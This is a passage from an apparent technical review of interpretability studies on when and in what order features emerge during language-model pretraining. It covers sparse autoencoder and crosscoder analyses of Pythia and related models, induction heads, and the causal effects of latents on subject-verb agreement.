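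Some of these latents may still matter later. Stecher and colleagues matched their longest-lasting latents back to step 0 and found that roughly a third were already weakly active at that point. These could have begun as token detectors that the model then learned to use.

### From token statistics to features

Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the "statistical learning phase", the model fits simple statistics of its training text, and in the "feature learning phase" it forms sparse features in superposition to reduce the loss further.

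The simplest statistics are unigram frequencies (how often each token occurs) and bigram frequencies (how often each token follows another). Each sets a floor for the loss of a model that uses only that statistic. For example, in a language with two tokens, A and B, B might make up a quarter of the text, with A always following B and B following A one time in three. A model that assigns both tokens equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that uses only the unigram frequencies can reach 0.56, the unigram entropy, and one that also uses the current token can reach 0.48, the bigram entropy. A lower loss would require longer context.

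To measure how well a model matches these statistics, Ge and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution and $Q$ is the true one, both estimated from 10 million tokens. It is zero when the two are identical. The unigram and bigram divergences fell to low values early in training in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In the smaller model, the loss came close to the unigram and bigram entropies at about the times when the matching divergences levelled off.

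The divergences prove little without the loss. As written, they average over all contexts that share the same current token, so a perfect model would also score zero. The loss shows that the early model does no better overall than a table of bigrams. But the loss is also an average, so a model could already be using longer context for some tokens while doing worse than the table on others.

The two populations of latents fit this account well. Predicting from bigrams requires only the identity of the current token, which the random embeddings already supply. The model can therefore improve a great deal by learning what to output after each token, without forming new features in its middle layers.

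Michaelov and colleagues show that the early statistical phase isn't peculiar to Pythia. Their regressions predict a word's log-probability from its unigram probability, its 5-gram probability (based on the four preceding words) and its similarity to the context. The coefficients, which measure how much weight each quantity gets, went through three phases:

- The unigram coefficient rises sharply from about zero, along with the one for similarity, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
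- The unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
- All three change more slowly and begin to stabilize.

This sequence appeared in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in the Stanford GPT-2 models, which used different training data. To test other architectures, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models, six each of Pythia's transformer design, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of these models had an overall correlation of at least 0.93. Mamba and RWKV don't use transformer-style attention, so the sequence probably comes from the task of predicting text. However, these 18 models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained for only 4,000 steps.

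Their results also suggest that Ge and colleagues' phases overlap. Models keep learning statistics, fitting longer and longer word sequences, while emergent latents are growing. At the end of training, the three quantities still explain at least half of the variance in every model's log-probabilities. Larger models move further away from unigram frequencies than smaller ones. So "statistical" is a fair description of what the model can do before step 1,000, and it remains true afterwards.

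### Activations contract, then spread out

Ge and colleagues also found evidence for two phases by adding up the dimensionality of all the latents at each checkpoint, using Elhage and colleagues' formula from the toy models. If features were arranged ideally, the total would equal the number of dimensions in the activation space. In Pythia-160M, the total fell at first, began rising around when emergent latents appear, and eventually reached roughly 540, about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Pythia-6.9B followed the same trend but reached a smaller share, probably because its dictionary was much smaller relative to its activation space. Ge and colleagues interpret the initial fall as the model compressing its initialization features to make room for new ones.

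A simpler explanation may be that the decoder vectors became more parallel, which also lowers the total. This would happen if all the activations moved towards a few shared directions, and several studies that use no dictionary found such a contraction.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one of them has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

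In both Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank of the activations collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold. Towards the end of this expansion, the Pythia models' agreement with word-sequence statistics from the training data peaked. The activations then contracted in most directions while accuracy on factual questions rose. The same pattern held at other depths in the network. Li and colleagues describe their evidence linking geometry to ability as mainly correlational.

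Other studies have also found the early contraction. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measured five runs of Pythia-410M and found that the activations quickly compressed and then expanded within the first 1,000 steps, as they came to reflect which token was present. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) had Pythia models generate eight tokens after each of 100 questions and found that the last-layer activations at those tokens were nearly parallel early in training. Models at that stage also tend to repeat the same token, which accounts for some of the similarity.

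A contraction could also produce the dip in initialization latents at step 128, because Ge and colleagues' rescaling shrinks every norm when the average activation gets longer. If training adds a part that all tokens share, perpendicular to the token-specific part and three times as long, rescaling leaves the token-specific part at 32% of its previous length. The token-specific part would recover when the shared part shrank. This explanation is untested, but checking it would require only the raw activation lengths at the checkpoints around step 128.

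### How far the birth rate falls

In Stecher and colleagues' results, even more of the change seems to happen in the first 1,000 steps. They report that the number of new features per step fell about 40-fold after this period and about another tenfold over the rest of training.

The gaps between checkpoints range from 1,000 to 40,000 steps, which makes the birth rate per step hard to interpret. Separately trained SAEs always have some latents that fail to match by chance, and these count as births. If every gap produced the same number of these false births, their rate per step over a 40,000-step gap would be one fortieth of the rate over the first 1,000 steps, even if the model had stopped changing.

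The raw counts in the paper's appendix help rule this out. Each is the number of pairs of a newly born latent and a token it fires on, summed over four layers.

| Model | Steps | Gaps | Births (thousands) | Births per gap (thousands) | Births per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0–1,000 | 1 | 1,288 | 1,288 | 1,288 |
| | 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 154 | 154 | 17 |
| | 10,000–143,000 | 4 | 91 | 23 | 0.7 |
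| Pythia-410M | 0–1,000 | 1 | 1,414 | 1,414 | 1,414 |
| | 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 287 | 287 | 32 |
| | 10,000–143,000 | 4 | 82 | 21 | 0.6 |

If every gap between checkpoints had the same number of births, the rate per step would fall 9-fold at step 1,000 and another 3.7-fold at step 10,000. The falls calculated from the counts are 75-fold and 25-fold for Pythia-160M, and 44-fold and 52-fold for Pythia-410M, so the decline is real and steeper than the headline figures. After the first gap, the number of births per gap, which doesn't depend on the gap's length, falls by a factor of 8 in Pythia-160M and 5 in Pythia-410M.

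After step 10,000, Pythia-160M has about 23,000 births per gap, less than 2% of the number in the first gap. Even if all of these late births were false, a constant background of failed matches couldn't explain the difference. But the background might not be constant, and the late counts are surprisingly low for SAEs trained separately. With 32 latents active on each of 20,000 tokens in four layers, a checkpoint has at most 2.56 million latent-token pairs, so the births in each late gap account for less than 1% of the activity. The appendix counts only "confirmed" births, and a filter at that stage could have removed many failed matches.

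A new latent that fires on 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one that fires on 100, and the latents that appeared early were unusually broad. In Pythia-160M, the number of latents whose firing patterns contained those of at least ten others rose from 190 at step 0 to 751 at step 1,000, then fell to 369 by step 10,000. The number of live latents hardly changed in the first 1,000 steps, going from 3,327 to 3,198, so broad latents were replacing narrow ones rather than adding to the total.

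Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds and with more SAE training, and each time at least 70% of the long-lasting latents were already broad at birth. Neither control varies the length of the gaps between checkpoints or compares two SAEs from the same checkpoint. Pythia's checkpoints would allow a much cleaner test, such as comparing births between steps 1,000 and 2,000 with births between steps 100,000 and 101,000. This test would also reduce another bias, since the late counts omit latents that form and disappear within a 40,000-step gap.

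### Is it the learning rate?

Pythia's learning rate rises from zero to its maximum over the first 1,430 steps, a standard precaution called warmup. So most emergent latents start to grow just as the model's weights begin to move quickly. If the rise is linear, adding up the learning rates shows how much training each interval contains, in steps at the full rate:

| Steps | Learning rate at the end (share of maximum) | Equivalent full-rate steps |
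|---|---|---|
| 0–128 | 9% | 6 |
| 128–512 | 36% | 86 |
| 512–1,000 | 70% | 258 |
| 1,000–2,000 | about 100% | 935 |

By this measure, almost three times as much training happens between steps 512 and 1,000 as in all the steps before. Changes that need the weights to move by a certain amount would therefore cluster around step 1,000 whatever the model was learning. Comparing the other Pythia seeds can't separate this effect from a true turning point, because they share the same schedule.

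The GPT-2 run offers a partial check. Its emergent latents also started to rise around step 1,000, but after 0.5 billion tokens, compared with Pythia's 2.1 billion. Michaelov and colleagues found that token counts explain the timing of their phases no better than step counts do. The models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, which trains on about 2 million. These results make it unlikely that features form once a model has read a fixed amount of text. The number of updates and the learning rate remain possible explanations.

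*Learning to Read Out* made the output layer of a 31-million-parameter model develop earlier by raising only that layer's learning rate. But the early phases may not depend on warmup, the gradual rise in learning rate at the start of training. Li and colleagues reproduced their sequence of geometric phases in a small linear model trained by gradient descent. They identified two necessary conditions, neither of which was warmup: some tokens are much more common than others, and the model has fewer dimensions than tokens. Settling the question for emergent latents would require training the same model with several warmup lengths and fitting a crosscoder to the activations of each run.

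### Sudden or gradual emergence

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps, which would mean that individual features appear abruptly. Ge and colleagues tested this by measuring how long each latent took to get from its first appearance to its peak norm, and found that some latents appeared abruptly while others grew slowly. Xu and colleagues concluded that most features form gradually, because their progress measure mostly rose in smooth curves. Features for single tokens tended to score high on this measure from the start, and those for broader concepts climbed during training.

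The two studies measured different things, which could explain some of the disagreement. The progress measure compares whole activations, so it reflects everything that a latent's top 25 tokens have in common. If those tokens are all plural nouns, for example, they are also all nouns and may share a position in the sentence. If the model learned each of these properties suddenly but at different times, the overall similarity would rise in several small steps and look gradual. Crosscoder norms instead make a latent's first appearance look more sudden, because the penalty and the gate suppress the latent while it is weak.

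Measuring the time to the peak is also misleading, because a latent that reaches 90% of its maximum within 1,000 steps and then rises slowly to 100% by the end of training would count as very slow. The time from 10% to 90% of the maximum would be more informative.

Xu and colleagues plot progress on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from step 500 to step 4,000 takes up a substantial part of the plot. Those steps are only 2.4% of the training run, so the same feature could reasonably be described as forming gradually or suddenly, depending on the time axis.

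Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show whether latents that emerge near step 1,000 do so abruptly or gradually. A feature that followed the smooth curve of the one-weight toy model and reached 10% of its final size at step 500 would reach 90% at step 1,400, with only the checkpoints at 512 and 1,000 in between. A feature that reached 10% at step 3,000 would have six checkpoints between 10% and 90%. The latents that emerge later are therefore much better evidence about abruptness than the large group that starts at step 1,000. The Stanford GPT-2 runs have a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, so a crosscoder fitted to those checkpoints could show whether the large group appears all at once or one latent at a time.

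## The order in which token, syntactic and semantic features appear

Most emergent latents start to grow around step 1,000, but they peak at very different times between then and the end of training. Several studies report that simple features generally appear before abstract ones. However, they define "simple" in different ways, and part of the result follows from some of these definitions.

### Token features and concept features

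Xu and colleagues call a latent token-level if it fires mainly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level latent fires on different tokens with related meanings. For example, a latent for user authentication fires on both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". Latents for the forms of one word, such as "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing", count as weakly concept-level. The researchers assigned these labels by reading each latent's top examples.

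They then followed the latents with the progress measure described earlier. For latent $i$ at step $t$, it is

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_{\mathrm{random}}^t),$$

where $A_i^t$ contains the activations at step $t$ on the latent's 25 top tokens from the final checkpoint, $A_{\mathrm{random}}^t$ contains those on random tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set. In Pythia-410M, token-level latents scored high from step 0 and concept-level ones mostly rose later, with the weakly concept-level ones in between. The pattern was similar in two other sizes of Pythia and, apart from a brief early collapse in one model, in the Stanford GPT-2 models.

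The high scores at step 0 follow almost directly from the definitions, because the measure at that point mostly reflects how often a latent's top inputs repeat a token. Random embeddings already make activations on the same token similar and activations on different tokens nearly perpendicular. If those similarities were exactly 1 and 0, a latent whose 25 top inputs are all "century" would score 1 before any training, and one with 25 different top tokens would score 0. A latent with 15 copies of "utilized" and 10 of "utilizing" would score 0.5, because half of its 300 input pairs match.

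The later rise of the concept-level curves is better evidence, because the model has to learn to treat different tokens alike. Xu and colleagues illustrate this stage with latents from checkpoints 15 to 21 (steps 5,000 to 11,000).

A latent can also score high before its feature has finished forming. At step 0, one latent fired on "firm" in every sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end of training, its top examples all used "firm" to mean a company. The measure uses only those final examples, which all contain the same token, so it would score this latent as well formed from the start, even though the model learned to distinguish the two senses later.

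Choosing the inputs at the final checkpoint also hides features that disappeared during training. If a concept formed at step 2,000 and disappeared by step 50,000, no final latent would represent it, so no curve would show its rise. The measure therefore covers only features that survived, and the order in which they appeared may differ from the order for all features. Choosing the top inputs separately at several intermediate checkpoints would show how much this affects the measured order.

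### Complexity ratings

Ge and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent latents from 1 to 5. It based each rating on the ten examples that activated the latent most strongly, shown with their surrounding text. A score of 1 meant a single word or token, 2 meant synonyms or words of one class, 3 meant phrases, categories or sentence structures, 4 meant high-level semantic structure, and 5 meant varied contexts with a common theme.

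A latent's complexity correlated with the time at which its decoder norm peaked ($r = 0.309$, $p = 0.002$), accounting for about a tenth of the variance in peak times. If both quantities were normally distributed, the more complex of two random latents would peak later about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 100 latents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48.

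A latent may also peak well after it first appears. Two latents could both emerge at step 1,000, with one levelling off at step 5,000 and the other growing until the end of training. The correlation would then show that complex features take longer to reach full strength, not that they appear later. However, the sample excluded initialization latents, which mostly respond to single tokens and are strong at step 0. Including them would probably have strengthened the correlation.

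### Induction heads and induction features

Ge and colleagues also used fixed rules to find three kinds of latent in Pythia-6.9B, which avoids asking anyone to judge what is abstract.

- A previous-token latent fires after one particular word. In its top 20 examples, more than 80% of the preceding tokens had to be the same word, while no token could account for 30% or more of the tokens it fired on.
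- An induction latent fires on the second A in a passage of the form "A B … A B", where the model can predict B by copying. It must not fire on the first A, and the top 20 examples had to contain at least 20 such cases.
- A context-sensitive latent fires densely in a particular kind of text. It had to fire more than 4,000 times in its top 20 examples, but on less than 2% of tokens overall.

The previous-token latents appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Most of the induction and context-sensitive latents appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

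Previous-token information should appear before induction because induction depends on it. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) explains that this takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token's predecessor into the residual stream. A head in the second layer uses this information to find a position whose predecessor matches the current token, then copies the token at that position to the output.

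Induction heads form much earlier than Ge and colleagues' induction latents. Barez and colleagues give a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for the models studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which would be 0.8% to 1.7% of a Pythia run. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads near step 1,000 in seven Pythia models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

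Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, date the onset more precisely. They feed a model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice and measure how much attention a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. They fit three straight segments to the best head's score over training and take the first bend as the onset. Across 35 models, including six from the Pythia suite, the number of steps before onset was approximately

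$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia, with $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, this gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. That figure is flattering, because batch and sequence size are used to calculate both counts. The formula still did well at predicting step counts for models left out of the fit, explaining mostly 80% to 90% of the variance. Model size had no detectable effect.

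| Event | Model | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads start to form | Pythia, from the formula | 390 |
| Induction heads present | Seven Pythia models | 1,000 |
| Previous-token latents | Pythia-6.9B | 1,000–5,000 |
| Latent for repeated text | Pythia-160M | From 2,000 |
| Induction latents | Pythia-6.9B | Mostly 10,000–100,000 |

The previous-token latents also appear late, at step 1,000 or later. If induction heads are forming by step 390, some earlier layer must already carry information about previous tokens by then. The heads and the latents therefore suggest the same order, but the latents suggest later times.

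The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the delay in induction latents. Ge and colleagues used layer 16 of 32, and most induction heads in the 24-layer and 40-layer models of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* were in the first half of the network. Early heads also seem to affect predictions, not just attend to the right place. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to models' accuracy at completing a repeated pair, and for Pythia it gives an onset of about 450 steps.

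More likely, the two methods date different things. The attention test uses random tokens, so it detects a general copying mechanism as soon as it starts to work. A latent has to fire on natural text, and those that meet the induction rule may represent particular kinds of repeated content, which the model could learn long after it can copy in general. The latents for repeated text in Pythia-160M support this explanation, because they contribute to the induction task and together cover every checkpoint after step 2,000. A direct test would run the repeated random sequences through the crosscoder and date the latents that fire only on the second copy.

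Yin and Steinhardt also studied function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as translating a word. These heads appeared near step 16,000, and many began as induction heads. The researchers speculate that function-vector heads perform a more abstract computation than induction heads. If so, this is another case of the simpler mechanism appearing first.

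### Token and concept latents in a bilingual model

Comparing all the latents at each checkpoint avoids selecting only those that persist to later checkpoints. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* with llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained separate TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of 24 at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. They didn't match latents between checkpoints, so the results couldn't be affected by matching errors that make features falsely seem to appear or disappear.

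Researchers examined the first 100 latents at each checkpoint and judged by hand whether the examples that activated each one most strongly contained one repeated token, different expressions of one meaning, related meanings, or no clear pattern. Token-level latents became more common from early to mid-training, and concept-level ones from mid-training to the end. The share with no clear pattern fell throughout. At step 10,000, one latent fired on "known" and another on the Japanese word for "equipment". At the end of training, one fired on passages that define terms, in both English and Japanese.

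They also sorted all the latents by language. A latent counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its top texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Most latents were mixed early in training, then more became specific to one language, and later the mixed share rose again. Only the later rise indicates that the model represents meanings shared by the two languages, because the early mixed latents fired on apparently random fragments, and such latents would look mixed in a corpus that is half English and half Japanese.

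The results agree with Xu and colleagues on the later part of the order but not on the start. They found token-level latents at step 0, whereas many latents in the bilingual model still had no clear meaning at steps 10 and 100. The difference could come from the deeper layer used in the bilingual study, or from the early contraction of activations that other studies found in Pythia, which would make tokens harder to tell apart. Each checkpoint has ten times as many training steps as the one before, so the study can't date the change from tokens to concepts precisely. With 100 labels, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

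### Academic subjects in Pythia-12B

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for much broader concepts. They trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using the activation at the last token of each of 26,074 exam questions. The SAE had only 512 latents and allowed one to be active per question. They applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints and counted how many of its well-labelled latents fired on at least one question.

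Fewer than 3% of the latents were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points by step 30,000 and rose by 55.9 by step 40,000. At the end, it exceeded 99%. Latents related to physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

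These dates are doubtful because the SAE learned its directions from the final checkpoint. If a feature rotates during training, the SAE can miss it in earlier checkpoints where it is already present. Each question can activate only one latent, so most latents would also be inactive whenever all the activations were nearly parallel. Either effect could cause the drop at step 30,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganizing its representations.

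The order of subjects may have a simpler explanation. The researchers assigned a latent to a subject if the latent's label was similar enough in meaning to the subject's name. Every early subject has at least 12 latents, while every late one has at most 7. The more latents a subject has, the more likely it is that at least one fires early. All three history latents are also among the 25 economics latents, so economics counts as early and history as late partly because of the 22 other latents on the economics list.

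They also compared finished models of different sizes. The share of concepts found jumped from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million. They had rotated each smaller model's activations to line up with those of the 12-billion-parameter model, and one measure of how well this alignment preserved the similarities between questions also rose sharply from 410 million parameters onward. The jump may therefore reflect the size at which the alignment starts to work, rather than the size at which models acquire the concepts.

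### Frequency, layers, dictionaries and labels

The apparent order from simple to abstract could be an order from common to rare, since toy models predict that rarer features form later. However, frequency can't explain why token features form before features for the categories those tokens belong to. Plural nouns as a group are more common than any one plural noun, so frequency alone would make the category feature form first. Token features come first because the random initial embeddings already contain them.

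Frequency could still affect the order among concept features. Few experiments have varied it directly, but Aoyama and colleagues studied induction heads by changing how many passages in the training text contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads grow faster and end up stronger. It had no statistically significant effect on when they started to form, but the estimated correlation was −0.64, so a real effect is possible.

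In another experiment with artificial text, the usefulness of repetition for prediction mattered more than its frequency. No induction heads formed when a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, even if repeated tokens were very common. A fair test of whether abstract features form late would therefore compare latents that fire equally often and are equally useful for prediction. Neither the complexity ratings nor the hand labels control for frequency or usefulness.

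The features a study finds depend on which layer it examines. Stecher and colleagues found that their long-lasting latents responded to character boundaries and word forms in early layers, and to discourse markers and broader properties of discourse in later ones. A study of an early layer will therefore find more token-level latents at every checkpoint than a study of a later one. Xu and colleagues' main results come from layer 4 of 24, although they also plotted the progress measure for layers 8, 12, 16 and 20.

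Dictionary width has a similar effect. A wide dictionary may have a separate latent for each common plural noun, where a narrow one has a single latent for all of them. Each study keeps its layer and width fixed, so neither choice should create a trend over training by itself. But the share of token-level latents can't be compared across studies.

Labels based on top examples can make a latent look simpler than it is. If a latent fires on all plural nouns but most strongly on "teachers", its ten best examples may show only that word. Random errors in the complexity scores would weaken any correlation with time. For instance, if 60% of the variance in the scores reflected real differences, the correlation of 0.309 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.40. A bias that depends on the checkpoint would be worse, but labelling latents from all checkpoints in shuffled order could guard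 against it.

### How firm the order is

Token identity comes before features that depend on context, and this is the best-supported part of the order. Token identity is available at step 0, while most other features in the middle layers start to form around step 1,000. Crosscoders and sequential SAEs both show this in Pythia and GPT-2. Results from the bilingual model support a later change from tokens to concepts, and Bayazit and colleagues found a similar change from token detectors to grammar detectors. The evidence that previous-token features precede induction features is reasonably good, because the circuit requires that order, but the dates (steps 1,000 to 5,000 and 10,000 to 100,000) come from one crosscoder. After step 1,000, a feature's complexity is a weak predictor of when it will peak.

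The evidence that syntactic features generally form before semantic ones is much weaker, since none of these studies sorted latents into those two groups. Ge and colleagues found that latents for plural nouns formed before latents marking the end of phrases like "near the desk", but both are syntactic. Behavioural tests show a mixed order. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), models learned which verbs take an object (syntactic) before step 100, distinctions between verb classes based on meaning (semantic) after step 100, and relative clauses (syntactic) after step 1,000.

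How much context a task requires may explain this order better. Whether a verb takes an object affects the next token, so a model can learn much of it from pairs of adjacent tokens, before any emergent features form. Relative clauses require the model to connect words that are further apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* also suggests that the order depends on which skills a task combines, since tasks that combine simpler skills mostly emerged after those skills. The order in which models reached fixed accuracy thresholds was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

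## When a feature starts to affect performance on a task

A large decoder norm shows that a feature is present in a model's activations. Whether the feature affects the model's predictions also depends on the layers above it. Suppose latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder vector $W_i^\theta$ at checkpoint $\theta$, and let $m$ be the model's score on a task. To a first approximation, the latent contributes

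$$f_i\,\big(W_i^\theta\cdot\nabla_a m^\theta\big) = f_i\,\lVert W_i^\theta\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_a m^\theta\rVert\cos\phi$$

to the score. The gradient $\nabla_a m^\theta$ is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest, and $\phi$ is the angle between it and the decoder vector. With $f_i = 2$, a norm of 1 and a gradient of length 0.5, the latent contributes nothing if the two vectors are perpendicular, and 0.6 if their cosine is 0.6. The layers above keep training, so the gradient keeps changing. A feature can therefore start or stop affecting the task without changing itself.

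Most of this work uses subject–verb agreement, a task for which some features are present but have no effect. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb. Removing those features from a plural subject made the model produce "is" instead of "are". The corresponding features for singular nouns had weaker effects, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

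Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, saw a similar gap in two-layer models that learned to close nested brackets. Linear probes could recover the nesting depth early in training, but removing the directions the probes used barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Depth still helped to compute where the model attends, so a feature that seems unused under one intervention may matter under another. The output layer can also hide a feature's effect. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes find a subject's number in the last hidden state at checkpoints where the model's outputs don't yet express it.

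Bayazit and colleagues (ACL 2026) estimate each latent's effect on agreement separately at each checkpoint.

### Choosing the checkpoints

Each example in their task pairs the beginning of a sentence with one correct and one wrong next token, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has". For Pythia and OLMo, they took 3,577 examples from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. The examples cover regular plurals, irregular plurals, and two kinds of sentence in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

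Bayazit and colleagues chose which checkpoints to compare by looking for jumps in plots of accuracy and of the cosine similarity between middle-layer activations at different checkpoints. Pythia-1B's accuracy rises from near 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. A smaller bend in the accuracy curve at 1 billion suggests that the model learns to pass some tests, such as irregular plurals, before the ones with distracting clauses.

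| Model | Checkpoints (tokens seen) | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 8 of 16 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 8 of 16 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 12 of 24 |

For each model, they trained one crosscoder on each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and one on the last three checkpoints together. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, and was trained on 400 million tokens of text. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

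The crosscoder trained on three Pythia checkpoints describes the earliest checkpoint much better than the latest. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 nats at 286 billion, which is more than the 0.35 or so reported in the paper's main text for widely spaced checkpoints. Part of the difference arises because the early model predicts badly even with its original activations, but the final model also uses information that the crosscoder misses.

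### Estimating a latent's effect

The score for an example is

$$m(x) = \log p(t_{\mathrm{wrong}}\mid x) - \log p(t_{\mathrm{correct}}\mid x),$$

which is lower when the model does better. A latent's indirect effect is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. For example, if the model gives "have" a probability of 0.06 and "has" 0.02, then $m = -1.10$. If both probabilities are 0.04 without the latent, $m$ is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. A positive effect means that the latent was helping.

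Measuring this directly would take one run of the model for every latent. Bayazit and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, which estimates all the effects together from ten gradient calculations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = -f_i\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{10}f}.$$

Each gradient is computed with all the latents at $k/10$ of their normal activation. Averaging over these points helps when a latent's effect levels off as its activation grows. Suppose $m = -(1-e^{-f})$, where $f$ is one latent's activation, normally 3. Removing the latent raises $m$ by 0.95. The gradient at full activation gives an estimate of only 0.15, because the curve is almost flat there, while the ten-point average gives 1.10. The estimate can still be wrong when latents interact, because it is computed by scaling all the latents together, whereas the indirect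 effect is measured by removing one and leaving the others on.

### The relative indirect effect

To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues divide the size of each effect by the sum over the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{c'}|}.$$

With three checkpoints, every latent gets three numbers that add up to 1. A latent with [1, 0, 0] affects the task only at the first checkpoint, and one with [0.33, 0.33, 0.33] affects it equally at all three. Three very different latents can have the same values:

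| Latent | Effect at 1B tokens | Effect at 4B | Effect at 286B | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | [0.60, 0.30, 0.10] |
| B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | [0.60, 0.30, 0.10] |
| C | 1.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 | [0.60, 0.30, 0.10] |

Latent B's effects are a tenth the size of A's. Latent C helps at first but makes agreement worse by the end, even though its relative indirect effect suggests it is still somewhat useful. The measure therefore shows how the size of one latent's effect changes over training, and is best read alongside the raw effects.

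On some tasks, an intervention's effect changes sign during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows one such case and contrasts it with agreement, where replacing the activation at the distracting noun had nearly the same effect at step 256 (+0.020) as at the end of training (+0.022). This is mildly reassuring, but the intervention replaces the whole activation at one word, so the effects of individual latents could still change sign.

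Bayazit and colleagues also set average effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did this before calculating the ratio, a latent whose effect rose from 0.09 to 0.11 would look entirely specific to the later checkpoint. They probably used the threshold mainly to select latents, because some of their published ratios include values of 0.01. If every nonzero effect were at least 0.1, a value that small would require a single latent to shift the score by more than 6 nats at another checkpoint.

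### Token detectors and grammar detectors

Bayazit and colleagues labelled the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint by reading the passages on which those latents fired most strongly. The labeller did not see the relative indirect effects.

In Pythia, the latents that had much of their effect at 1 billion tokens respond to particular words or word endings. One detects "man" ([0.52, 0.01, 0.46]), another "woman", and others nouns ending in "-ists" or "-ans". Three of the seven latents specific to 4 billion tokens detect plural nouns more generally, including one for nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". At 286 billion, one latent detects nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" ([0.00, 0.18, 0.82]), and another detects prepositions. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors for specific tokens give way to more abstract grammatical ones.

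The complete lists fit this account less well. Of the nine latents specific to Pythia's final checkpoint, three detect names, two detect line breaks and one has no label. In OLMo's three-checkpoint comparison, the latent for nouns formed from verbs is specific to the earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. Three of the seven latents specific to the 3-trillion-token checkpoint detect line breaks. Plural-noun detectors matter in both models, but detectors for nouns formed from verbs matter at different points in training.

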